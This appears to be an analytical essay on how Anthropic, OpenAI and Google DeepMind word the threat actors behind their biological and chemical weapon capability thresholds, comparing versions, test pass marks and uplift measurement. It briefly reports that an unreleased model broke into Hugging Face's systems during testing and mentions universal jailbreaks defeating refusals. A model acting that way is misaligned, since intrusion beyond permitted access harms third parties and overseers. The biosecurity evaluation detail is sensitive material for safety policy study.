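# How frontier safety frameworks define the actors behind their capability thresholds

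## How a capability threshold names its threat actor

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how capable a model can become before it needs stronger safeguards, and which safeguards it then needs. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first such policy followed that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. The earliest came from Anthropic (the Responsible Scaling Policy), OpenAI (the Preparedness Framework) and Google DeepMind (the Frontier Safety Framework). These companies adopted their policies voluntarily, but lawmakers have since drawn on them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that build on these policies.

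Each framework centers on capability thresholds, which describe things that call for stronger safeguards once a model can do them or help a person do them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, Google identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then determines the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause it. Tests during development, which Google calls early warning evaluations, show how close a model is to a level.

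Companies differ in what they do when a model reaches a threshold. Under OpenAI's two levels, a model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. According to GovAI, Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before the next level. Anthropic has since separated what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. In each case, the exact wording of a threshold determines how early a company must put safeguards in place or hold a model back.

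### Why the user matters

OpenAI says its thresholds cover both what a system might help someone do and what it might do alone. For the first kind, the developer has to decide who is being helped.

Whether a model's answer makes a difference depends on what the reader could have managed without it, so nobody can tell from the text alone. Suppose a model explains why a laboratory culture keeps dying and how to rescue it. A microbiologist with ten years of laboratory experience already knew this, and the answer saves her an hour. The same answer lets a recent engineering graduate continue when he would otherwise have given up.

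A threat actor is the person, group or state that a threshold describes as using the model to cause harm. Google defines misuse risk in terms of such actors, and includes people who use a stolen model as well as people who use a released one. Uplift is how much using the model increases an actor's ability to cause harm. The baseline is whatever tools the actor is assumed to have without the model. Most of the thresholds that name an actor concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

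For a given actor and a given task, uplift can be written as a subtraction:

uplift = (chance of success with the model) − (chance of success with the baseline alone)

As an invented example, the microbiologist might go from 70 percent to 72 percent and the graduate from 1 percent to 15 percent. The same model would then provide an uplift of 2 percentage points for her and 14 for him on the same task.

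The number of potential actors also matters. Far more people hold a science or engineering degree than have spent a career working on dangerous pathogens, so a modest uplift to the larger group can add more expected harm than a large uplift to the smaller one. This reasoning affected Anthropic's security measures in May 2025, when the company narrowed the list of insiders those measures had to stop. Its changelog, reprinted in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explained that the lower weapons threshold concerned large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model. Such access was more likely to come from a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's refusals on any topic, than from an employee stealing the model. Theft would have mattered much more if Anthropic had been worried chiefly about one state laboratory.

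### One threshold in six parts

The "High" threshold for biology and chemistry in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example to analyze because nearly everything such a threshold can specify appears in it or directly beside it.

| Part | How OpenAI fills it |
|---|---|
| Actor | "novice" actors, glossed as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" |
| Degree of help | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables" the actor |
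| Task | to "create" the weapon |
| Type of agent | "known biological or chemical threats" |
| Baseline | "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021" |
| Severity of harm | given outside the sentence: more likely and more frequent terror attacks, with "severe harm" defined in a footnote |

The actor is less of a beginner than the word "novice" suggests, since OpenAI requires some relevant technical background.

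The degree of help must meet two conditions. "Counterfactual" assistance changes the outcome compared with what would have happened otherwise, so the term has no meaning until someone specifies the baseline. "Enables" means that the novice must end up able to do the task, and getting closer is not enough. The sentence does not quantify "meaningful". In practice, OpenAI sets threshold scores in advance on automated tests, and a higher score suggests that a model may have crossed the capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders, then weighs all the evidence and makes a judgment.

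OpenAI's threshold refers to creating a weapon. Read literally, this leaves out obtaining a finished weapon and using it, although OpenAI's tests cover every stage from the first idea through acquisition to release. Anthropic's threshold itself covers people who create or obtain a weapon and deploy it. A model that helped only with dispersal would therefore fit Anthropic's wording more easily than OpenAI's.

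The word "known" limits the sentence to agents that already exist or that someone has documented. Novel agents, meaning newly designed or modified ones, fall under OpenAI's Critical level.

The baseline year of 2021 predates the chatbots that most people have used. OpenAI gives the same year as an example in one of its criteria for deciding which kinds of capability to track. A capability qualifies as "net new" only if existing tools could not already produce the outcome at that scale, for that cost or "by that threat actor". OpenAI therefore has to consider the actor before it writes any threshold.

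The High threshold sentence leaves out only severity. OpenAI supplies it in the next column of its table, which describes the risk as a significant rise in the likelihood and frequency of biological or chemical terrorism, and in a footnote, which defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The two columns name different actors. The threshold refers to novices, while the risk refers to "non-state actors", which would also include a wealthy extremist group with trained chemists. OpenAI seems to assume that giving novices this new ability would increase the number of attacks the most. That is plausible, but it leaves better-qualified non-state actors outside the High threshold sentence.

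### Changing only the actor

If OpenAI's sentence replaced the novice with a specialist who has worked on dangerous pathogens for years, and its other five parts stayed the same, the threshold would be harder to cross. The specialist could perhaps already have made a known agent with the tools of 2021, and a model can give little counterfactual help with something its user can already do. A very capable model might save the specialist months of work and still not meet the threshold as worded.

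The threshold is crossed soonest for people who fall just short of succeeding on their own. It requires "assistance that enables," and less skilled actors have more room for assistance but are harder to enable. For someone who has never studied science, the model must supply the background knowledge, notice mistakes the user cannot describe, and make up for a lack of practical experience. Only a much stronger model could do this. OpenAI's choice of someone with a basic relevant background puts the line nearer to the point where the threshold is crossed soonest than either extreme of skill would, though how near depends on how much "basic" covers.

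The choice of actor can change the test as well as the pass mark, because skilled people also get more out of a model by asking better questions and recognizing wrong answers. OpenAI tries to allow for this by testing for the full capability that the adversary in its threat model (its account of how the harm would come about) could extract. If the company plans to release a model's weights (its numerical parameters), its testers should also retrain the model, since anyone could do so after the release.

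The published frameworks rarely change only the actor from one threshold to the next. At its Critical level for biology, OpenAI replaces the novice with an expert and the known agent with a highly dangerous novel one. Anthropic's lower threshold likewise covers individuals or groups with a basic technical background and non-novel weapons, while its upper threshold covers well-resourced teams and novel weapons. Changing both makes sense because, if experts can already make known agents, a threshold about experts needs a task they cannot yet do. But a reader comparing the two levels cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the actor and how much from the weapon.

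The actor named in a threshold also affects the safeguards attached to it. At its lower threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a convincing case that its model does not much raise the odds of a catastrophe caused by a lone user or a fairly small team. At the upper threshold, the case must also cover attackers with ample money and staff, which Anthropic expects to require security at roughly the fourth level of a scale from the research organization RAND.

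*Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes two CBRN thresholds in Google's current framework that name the same actor and differ only in the severity of harm. Both concern uplift to "low to medium resourced actors". One applies where the added harm would be severe. The other, which Google introduced in April 2026 as a Tracked Capability Level, applies where the harm would be significant but not severe.

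Some thresholds do not specify an actor. OpenAI sets its High threshold for cybersecurity at a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets from start to finish. This definition does not depend on who uses the model, so the subtraction above cannot be applied without adding a user whom OpenAI did not specify.

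### The versions and their dates

All three companies have rewritten their frameworks, some of them several times, so a quotation from one of these documents needs a date.

| Year | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.0 (September 19) | Beta (December 18) | |
| 2024 | 2.0 (October 15) | | 1.0 (May 17) |
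| 2025 | 2.1 (March 31), 2.2 (May 14) | 2 (April 15) | 2.0 (February 4), 3.0 (September 22) |
| 2026 | 3.0 (February 24), 3.1 (April 2), 3.2 (April 29), 3.3 (May 26), 3.4 (July 8) | Rewrite announced (August 18) | 3.1 (April 17) |

Many of these updates did not change the weapons thresholds. According to Anthropic's changelog, version 2.1 added a threshold about state programs, version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel weapons. The July 2026 update covered reporting rules and automated research. Google's version 3.1 was still its latest when Rijo wrote on September 23, 2026.

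OpenAI's position is less settled. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. This document is separate from its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On August 7, the company disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. Another of its unreleased models had meanwhile broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing.

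OpenAI announced a rewrite of its safety framework on August 18. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) uses the milder word "evolve" and gives two aims: to bring the company's safeguards together across training and deployment, and to better reflect what future models can do and the environments they work in. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the existing document as mostly dating back to 2023. That somewhat understates the changes in the April 2025 edition, which dropped the "low" and "medium" levels and moved nuclear and radiological risks out of the main categories.

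In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no model at the Critical level and that it expected to update its framework again before any model reached that level. But when it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* on September 1, 2026, it still linked to the April 2025 framework as the standard it had applied. OpenAI does not seem to have published a successor to that framework yet.

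It is hard to tell from the August announcement whether the rewritten framework will still refer to a novice. The threshold that Astra crossed doesn't specify a user, because it concerns a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention. OpenAI described changes related to monitoring, alignment and the isolation of models during training, but did not mention the biology thresholds or the actors they specify.

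## Novices and people with basic technical backgrounds

OpenAI's novice is one example of a lower-tier actor, meaning the less skilled or less resourced person or group that a framework describes. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also described this actor by skill or education, but the three companies have set different levels.

| Version | Lower-tier actor | Example or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (September 2023) | No skill level; "non-state attackers" expected first | About ten very well-resourced groups excluded |
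| OpenAI Beta, High (December 2023) | "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" | "introductory undergraduate biology course" |
| OpenAI Beta, Critical (December 2023) | "anyone" | None |
| Google 1.0 (May 2024) | "non-expert" | None |
| Anthropic 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | "undergraduate STEM degrees"; "no initial specialized expertise" |
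| OpenAI 2, High (April 2025) | "novice", meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | None |
| Anthropic 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | "undergraduate STEM degrees" |

STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

### Anthropic's science graduate

The first version of Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2023) set no skill level for attackers. It placed its misuse threshold at a model that would substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe, whether by spreading capabilities, lowering costs or enabling new methods of attack. The company expected this added risk to come first from "non-state attackers". A footnote listed hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial spies, and excluded about ten non-state actors with state-level resources or state backing. Because the list sorts attackers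 by affiliation and resources, a terrorist group would fall under the threshold whether its members were trained chemists or had left school at sixteen.

In an appendix, Anthropic left the actor to be defined in later threat models, which would specify "which actors, with what goals" might attempt which attack. It acknowledged disagreement about every layer of that exercise. In its plans for testing safeguards, Anthropic suggested experiments on people with expertise similar to that of real threat actors, some with access to the model and some without. Anyone running such an experiment would first have to decide how much expertise real threat actors have.

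Version 2.0, about thirteen months later, specified the actor's level of expertise. Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate STEM degrees, to create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. It reasoned that such a model could greatly increase the number of actors able to cause this sort of damage.

An appendix to version 2.0 described the same actor more fully, as a person or group with a basic STEM background, funding, up to a year of time and "no initial specialized expertise". The word "initial" implies that the actor can learn along the way, so a graduate who spent eight months practicing laboratory techniques would still count. In a footnote, Anthropic said it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a list of particular CBRN capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards,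 but treated the list as sensitive and planned to share it only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

Anthropic kept both descriptions in version 2.2 and labeled the threshold CBRN-3. In the February 2026 rewrite, it kept the phrase about basic technical backgrounds but dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the threshold and limited it to weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". It also removed the appendix, which had specified the year, the funding and the lack of initial expertise. The July 2026 wording is the same.

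Narrowing the threshold from all four kinds of weapon to chemical and biological weapons also left the typical member of the group further from success, even though Anthropic did not edit the description of the group. "STEM" includes graduates in physics, computing and civil engineering, but the remaining weapons call for biology or chemistry. A physics degree, for example, is some preparation for work on a nuclear or radiological device but much weaker preparation for growing a pathogen.

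### OpenAI's introductory biology course

OpenAI's first framework (2023) rated a model High if it enabled anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a CBRN threat. Its example of basic training was an introductory undergraduate biology course, which a student can finish in a few months. Anthropic also used the word "basic", but its example usually takes three or four years.

The 2023 framework also had a clause at the Critical level for a model that enabled "anyone" to create a known CBRN threat. OpenAI explained that extending this ability to people with basic training would be "a major increase in accessibility" and would require drastic action, especially for biological and chemical weapons, whose materials are easier to obtain. It said that extending the ability to anyone would maximize accessibility.

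Under its 2023 rules, OpenAI could not release a model that still rated High after safeguards, and could not continue developing one that still rated Critical. If a model's help extended beyond biology students to people with no scientific training, OpenAI would have had to stop developing it as well as withhold it.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed the example and the "anyone" clause, and introduced the novice. The change log entry that redefines the High and Critical levels gives no reason for rewording the actor, but it suggests why the "anyone" clause no longer fit. Critical now refers to a qualitatively new kind of threat with no ready precedent. If untrained people began making known agents, more people would pose a familiar threat. This does not explain why OpenAI left the clause out altogether. The framework now does not distinguish between a model that enables people with a little relevant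 training and one that enables nearly everybody, although the second could create far more potential attackers.

Public explanations have been even looser. In June 2025, when OpenAI executives expected some successors of the company's o3 model to reach the High level, Fortune (2025) explained "novice uplift" as allowing people with limited scientific knowledge to create dangerous weapons. Such people may have no relevant technical background, so this description is closer to the 2023 term "anyone" than to the 2025 definition of a novice.

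Version 1.0 of Google's framework, published in May 2024, referred to a "non-expert" whom a model might help to develop known biological threats. The term sets an upper limit on skill but no lower one, so it covers both a biology student and someone who has never studied science. Google now describes this actor by resources instead.

### Five people under four wordings

The differences are easiest to see with particular people. Suppose the weapon is a known biological agent, which gives the word "relevant" a fairly definite meaning, and consider five invented people:

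- a physics graduate who has studied no biology since school
- a history graduate who passed one introductory biology course at university
- a hospital laboratory technician with no degree, who has cultured bacteria from patients' samples for ten years
- a software engineer with a computer science degree
- a hobbyist who learned to grow and modify yeast at home from books and videos

| Person | Anthropic 2.0 to 3.4 | OpenAI 2023, High | OpenAI 2025, High | Google 1.0 |
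|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics graduate | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes |
| History graduate with one biology course | Probably not | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Laboratory technician | Probably | Yes | Yes by the definition, doubtful by the word "novice" | Probably |
| Software engineer | Yes | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Self-taught hobbyist | Unclear | Unclear | Probably | Yes |

Anthropic's wording covers the physics graduate and the software engineer because both hold STEM degrees. OpenAI's 2023 wording excludes them for a biological weapon because neither has training in a relevant field, though the physics graduate could have qualified if the weapon were nuclear. The 2023 wording does cover the history graduate, who matches the example OpenAI gave, but she falls well short of Anthropic's wording.

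The technician probably has the most useful skills of the five, but she is hard to classify under any wording that sets a minimum. She has a technical background as the term is ordinarily understood, but not the degree that Anthropic uses to illustrate it. From 2024 to early 2026, Anthropic's condition of "no initial specialized expertise" might have excluded her for being too skilled. OpenAI's 2025 definition includes her, though few people would call someone with ten years of laboratory experience a novice.

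Whether the definition covers hobbyists depends on a single word. OpenAI's 2023 framework uses "training", which suggests a course or a teacher, while the 2025 version uses "background", which more easily fits someone self-taught. The change probably brings self-taught people into the definition, though OpenAI may not have intended it to.

Even when it is clear who belongs to the group, the threshold depends on whether a model must enable some members or all of them. Suppose that, in a series of increasingly capable models, the first enables only the technician to make the agent, the next also enables the hobbyist, a later one the history graduate, and the last one the software engineer. If enabling some members is enough, the first model crosses the threshold, but if a model must enable every member, the threshold isn't crossed until the last one.

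OpenAI's phrase "anyone with" suggests that every member of the group must succeed, while Anthropic's "individuals or groups" suggests that only some must. Neither company states what share is required, so a broader definition may not be more cautious. Adding people with little relevant knowledge delays the crossing of a threshold if every member must succeed, and has no effect if only a few must. Anthropic's inclusion of software engineers could therefore make its threshold harder to cross or make no difference, but would not make it easier to cross.

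### What "e.g.", "basic" and "relevant" leave open

Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree as an example ("e.g.") of a basic technical background, but does not specify whether it is the minimum, the maximum or typical. It is therefore unclear whether the group includes a final-year student or someone with a two-year technical diploma, who both fall just below that level, or someone with a master's degree in microbiology, who is above it.

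The companies clearly intend the lower threshold to exclude experts, but "basic" can describe a minimum or a maximum. If it sets only a minimum, the threshold also covers a virologist, who has a basic technical background too. OpenAI adds the label "novice" and has a separate threshold for experts. Anthropic's condition about specialized expertise used to exclude the virologist explicitly, but since February 2026 readers have had to infer the exclusion from the contrast with the upper threshold. Pharmacists, veterinarians and people with master's degrees fall somewhere between the two tiers.

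OpenAI's current threshold covers biological and chemical threats together, but it does not specify which of them a novice's "relevant" background must be relevant to. A chemistry graduate's background is relevant to making a toxic chemical but much less so to growing a virus. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that it prioritizes biological tests, because biological threats could be more severe, and uses the results as indicators for the whole category. In practice, it is therefore more natural to read "novice" as a biology student, although the definition does not exclude a chemistry graduate.

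Since April 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have both used the phrase "basic technical background" with only small variations, but this does not show that they have agreed on a standard. The only example of schooling that OpenAI has given in its framework is a single course, which it later dropped, while Anthropic's example is a degree. OpenAI may have dropped the course because it wanted a more educated actor or because it thought the example unnecessary, and its framework is compatible with both explanations.

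### Degrees and laboratory skill

Education is a convenient way to describe an actor. Experimenters can check degrees and recruit people who hold them. Education statistics show roughly how many such people exist, which is useful when the worry is that a model will enlarge the pool of possible attackers. A degree is also some evidence that a person can follow technical writing, do the necessary calculations and persist with a long project, all of which would help someone who planned to spend a year on a weapon with a model's assistance.

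A STEM degree is weak evidence of laboratory skill. Many degrees in mathematics and computing involve no laboratory work, and a physics graduate may never have kept a culture alive. An introductory biology course might include several afternoons in the laboratory or none. A hospital technician with no degree, meanwhile, may do laboratory work every day. A microbiology degree would be better evidence than a STEM degree in general, but graduates would still vary in practical experience.

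OpenAI's documents suggest that practical skill is important. The company describes its biological and chemical category as including skill-building and assistance with laboratory work, and its tests cover troubleshooting laboratory processes. In 2023, OpenAI listed tacit knowledge, which people usually acquire through practice and seldom write down, among the kinds of help that might make even experts more capable. If lack of practice is a large part of what stops people, an actor definition should specify how much practice the person has had. The lower-tier wordings at all three companies leave this out.

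A model may also make a credential less informative over time. Lecture courses mostly teach textbook knowledge, which is what a model can most readily provide. As models improve, the difference between the physics graduate and the history graduate should therefore shrink, while the technician keeps any advantage from her hands-on training. A model that was very good at coaching people through laboratory work could erode that advantage too. Experiments are needed to find out how much, and their results will depend partly on who takes part. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), an early experiment with GPT-4, involved biology experts and students, categories that are again based largely on education.

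A company could instead define the actor by existing skills, for example as someone who can follow a routine protocol for culturing harmless bacteria without supervision but has never worked with a dangerous pathogen. The physics graduate would need some practice to meet this definition, and whether the technician met it would depend on whether her hospital sends her samples containing dangerous pathogens. The disadvantages are that nobody keeps statistics on such people, recruiting them would require a practical test, and chemical weapons would need a separate definition.

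### The argument over loose wording

Loose wording lets a company respond to evidence it did not foresee. If testers found that a model was especially helpful to self-taught hobbyists, a strict rule about degree holders would give the company an excuse to ignore the result. OpenAI allows for such cases by relying on "holistic judgment", which includes judging how reliable the tests were. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its 2026 rewrite, saying that it cannot yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

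A vague definition of the actor can lead to more caution if the developer has to show that its model is below the threshold. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, and otherwise to act as though the model had passed it. A company that read this rule conservatively would apply the stronger safeguards if it was unsure whether a technician counted as someone with a basic technical background.

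Each company interprets its own definitions. In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic left unintentional ambiguities to the judgment of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and company leaders decide whether to accept it. These people also have commercial reasons to release models, and a loose definition makes it harder for outsiders to object to a convenient interpretation.

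Critics have raised this problem about both editions of OpenAI's framework. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, from the blog thezvi, welcomed the 2023 edition but called it "very vague" and said it depended on people honoring its spirit and not gaming the metrics. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from ailabwatch, said it was "not clear" which capability the 2025 edition's High threshold for biology and chemistry was about. Anthropic concedes part of the point, noting that one party's view of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

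Most arguments for flexibility concern how to weigh evidence, and a company can keep that flexibility while defining the actor precisely. It also has little reason to keep the definition secret. Describing how much schooling or laboratory practice the imagined attacker has would not teach anyone to make a weapon, whereas a list of dangerous capabilities could help an attacker, so Anthropic has good reason to withhold one. A better argument for leaving the actor vague is that nobody yet knows which background matters most. Even so, a company could choose a provisional definition, publish its reasons and revise it as experimental results come in.

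Anthropic has repeatedly revised its policy's threshold for automated research, which it says "has proven difficult to operationalize". That threshold now specifies costs within a factor of five of those of human staff, and a comparison with earlier progress over at least three generations of models. Anthropic has not refined its description of people with basic technical backgrounds in this way. In 2024 it also committed to clarifying unintentional ambiguities in the policy's next update. The July 2026 version no longer includes that commitment, though it still gives the Responsible Scaling Officer the power to interpret the policy.

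One likely reason is that the question has become less urgent for Anthropic. The company already applies the protections that go with the lower weapons threshold and plans to maintain or improve them, so defining the actor more exactly would not change how it treats its leading models. The wording matters more to other developers, since Anthropic now presents its thresholds as recommendations for the whole industry. A smaller company checking whether its newest model has reached the lower threshold would still have to decide whether to test it with biology students, physics graduates or laboratory technicians.

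## What "expert" means as a threshold actor

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both used an expert as their upper-tier actor in biology. OpenAI referred to experts at three levels of its December 2023 framework, and Google DeepMind (2024) did so once in version 1.0 of its framework. Only one of these four references remains in the companies' frameworks.

| Version and level | What the model helps an expert do | What happened to the clause |
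|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Beta, Medium (December 2023) | Create a known CBRN threat | Dropped in April 2025 with the whole level |
| OpenAI Beta, High (December 2023) | Develop a novel threat | Dropped in April 2025 |
| OpenAI Beta, Critical (December 2023) | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat | Kept in April 2025 for biology and chemistry |
| Google 1.0 (May 2024) | Develop novel biological threats that could cause a high-severity incident | Dropped later, when Google began describing actors by resources |

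OpenAI has never defined "expert". It came closest in the Medium clause, which referred to "existing experts in CBRN-related advanced fields". Google wrote "expert (i.e. PhD or above)", where "i.e." makes the doctorate a definition rather than an example, but it did not specify the subject. Read literally, Google's definition includes someone with a new doctorate in astronomy and excludes a laboratory manager with a master's degree who has worked on viruses for thirty years.

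In 2023, OpenAI gave a reason for each of its levels. At Medium, it thought a model might teach experts critical information faster than existing resources could, but considered the risk limited because experts already had "significant domain expertise and reputation". OpenAI could release a model rated Medium, so helping experts make known weapons would not by itself have blocked a release. At High, it treated even a weak novel threat as an early sign of catastrophic ones, against which vaccines and other defenses would be much weaker or nonexistent. Its example at Critical was an agent that could kill millions of people, comparable to those in the most dangerous class used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

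OpenAI said it removed the "low" and "medium" levels in 2025 because they had played no operational part in its work, but it did not explain why it removed experts from the High level. The new definitions may be part of the reason, since High now covers increases in existing kinds of risk and Critical covers new kinds with no ready precedent. A weak but novel threat developed by an expert fits neither definition well. But OpenAI said in 2023 that it watched for such threats because they provide early warning, and that reason is as valid now as it was then.

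OpenAI now ranks help to experts with known agents very low. In its 2026 document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model that "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts" belongs in the lowest of three CBRN tiers, together with models hardly more useful than a search engine. OpenAI does not specify how far the barriers can fall before a model leaves that tier. A model that saved experts a year of work on a known agent could apparently stay there, as long as it did not also enable novices.

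### User, standard or substitute

In all four clauses, the expert is the user whom the model helps. Developers also use experts as a standard that a model's help must match, or as people whose work the model would take over. OpenAI's middle CBRN tier concerns novices, but one sign that a model has reached it is that it provides information "similar to direct interactions with subject matter experts". In 2023, OpenAI worried that a model might "substitute in for or accelerate a professional" in cyberattacks, which covers both replacing an expert and helping one.

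Each meaning of "expert" requires a different test. To measure how much a model helps expert users, researchers have to compare how experts perform with and without it. OpenAI tested GPT-4o for uplift to both biology experts and novices, using questions relevant to creating a biological threat.

Researchers can check whether a model matches experts by giving both the same questions, without anyone having to use the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes four such tests for the High threshold. In three of them, the pass mark is roughly the 80th percentile of expert scores. In the fourth, on tacit knowledge, it is the score for choosing the experts' most common answer to every question.

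| Test | Experts | Pass mark | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 36 virology experts | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | Number not given | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 12 scientists with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

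OpenAI treated Astra as High partly because it passed three of the four tests when refusals counted as correct. The threshold is about novices, but the tests are relevant because a model that answers like an expert gives a novice something like an expert to consult. Still, a novice may not know what to ask or be able to carry out the advice. OpenAI calls the rating precautionary and says laboratory studies of uplift might change it.

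Testing whether a model can replace an expert requires letting it do the whole job alone. The second clause of OpenAI's Critical threshold covers this case, and a model meets it if it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a relevant test by Sequitur Research. In a simulated laboratory, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate the instruments and recover from its own mistakes, with no further guidance once a run began. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be concerning.

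A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on another. A virologist might learn little from a model that answered questions exactly as well as she did. A model that could not finish any project alone might still save her weeks by checking her calculations and finding errors in her protocols.

### Expertise belongs to a field

People are experts only in particular fields. Three biologists with doctorates would all be experts under Google's definition, even if one models fish populations, one works out the shapes of proteins, and one studies how influenza viruses mutate. The fish biologist may never have grown a cell culture. The protein scientist could probably help redesign a protein but might not know how to keep a virus alive. The influenza researcher would have to learn new routines to work with an unrelated virus.

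OpenAI allows for this when it recruits experts for its tests. The protocols in its unpublished set come from scientists with doctorates in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering. For the published protocols, the company compared Astra with scientists who had a PhD and more than a year of laboratory experience. It says some of its troubleshooting questions can be answered only by people who have tried the protocol themselves, so expertise depends on experience with particular procedures as well as on discipline. The 36 virology experts averaged only 22.1 percent on questions in their own field, though they received credit only if they picked out every true statement and no false ones.

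An ordinary biology doctorate also provides no experience with weapons. OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into the stages of ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. A research career might give someone practice with some of these stages, but academic scientists have no reason to learn how to release a pathogen. OpenAI seems to have recognized this in 2023, when its examples of useful help to experts included supplier information and "plans for distribution".

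An expert is therefore a novice for part of the project, and a model may help her most outside her own specialty. This weakens the assumption that experts have little to gain from help with known agents. It also makes the remaining Critical clause harder to interpret. Developing a highly dangerous novel agent could require knowledge of viral evolution, protein design and immunology. Few people know all three fields, and OpenAI does not specify which of them its expert already knows. Anthropic avoids part of this problem by including expert-backed teams in its upper threshold.

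### Why uplift to experts is hard to measure

Experts often perform well without a model, which leaves little room for improvement. If 80 percent can already complete a laboratory task, the uplift cannot exceed 20 percentage points. To detect a rise from 80 to 90 percent under the usual statistical conventions, a trial would need about 200 experts in each group. The largest expert group in the table above had 36 people, and some pathogens have far fewer specialists than virology as a whole.

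Novel agents pose the reverse problem. Almost every expert would fail with or without a model, and nobody could responsibly ask them to try. Researchers can substitute harmless tasks, but a real project of this kind might take years, and models change much faster. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). By the end of a year-long trial, the company would already have replaced the model being tested.

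OpenAI tested Astra for the Critical threshold without any expert users. It gave the model four prediction tasks based on laboratory data:

- how well variants of a viral shell assemble
- how mutations affect a human protein
- which bat coronaviruses can enter cells through the receptors of which mammals
- how a virus that infects bacteria evolves

Astra scored below the pass mark on all four tests. For example, it scored 0.53 on the first task, which had a pass mark of 0.60, and 0.45 on the coronavirus task, which had a pass mark of 0.75. OpenAI set the pass marks for the three newest tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and said each one was difficult to choose.

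These scores bear on the expert clause only if a model that predicts poorly alone would also be of little help to an expert. That is often a fair assumption, but an expert can discard a model's bad suggestions and pursue its good ones, so the two together may do better than the model's score implies. A high score could overstate the model's value to experts, because they may already have specialized software that is just as good. OpenAI used to compare its models' DNA designs with those of Ledidi, a freely available design program. Astra beat Ledidi only 11 percent of the time, so an expert who already used Ledidi would have gained little from asking Astra for designs. OpenAI has since retired that test because it relied on another model's predictions, not laboratory results, to determine which design was better.

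Outside testers have reported on expert users more directly. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes "meaningful expert uplift on dual-use tasks" (those with both beneficial and harmful applications), though the model still needed human input because its judgment was limited. OpenAI treated the model as High, not Critical, in biology and chemistry. That rating is consistent with SecureBio's finding, because a model can speed up an expert's research considerably without enabling her to develop a catastrophic new pathogen. But OpenAI no longer has a threshold for expert uplift below that level. In 2023, a finding like SecureBio's could have counted toward Medium, or toward High if the uplift had extended to novel threats.

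Some models are also meant to help experts. OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind-5.5 for work such as medicinal chemistry and assistance with laboratory protocols, and rated it High but below Critical. A threshold that covered all help to experts would classify this model's intended use as dangerous, so an expert clause has to specify a harmful task.

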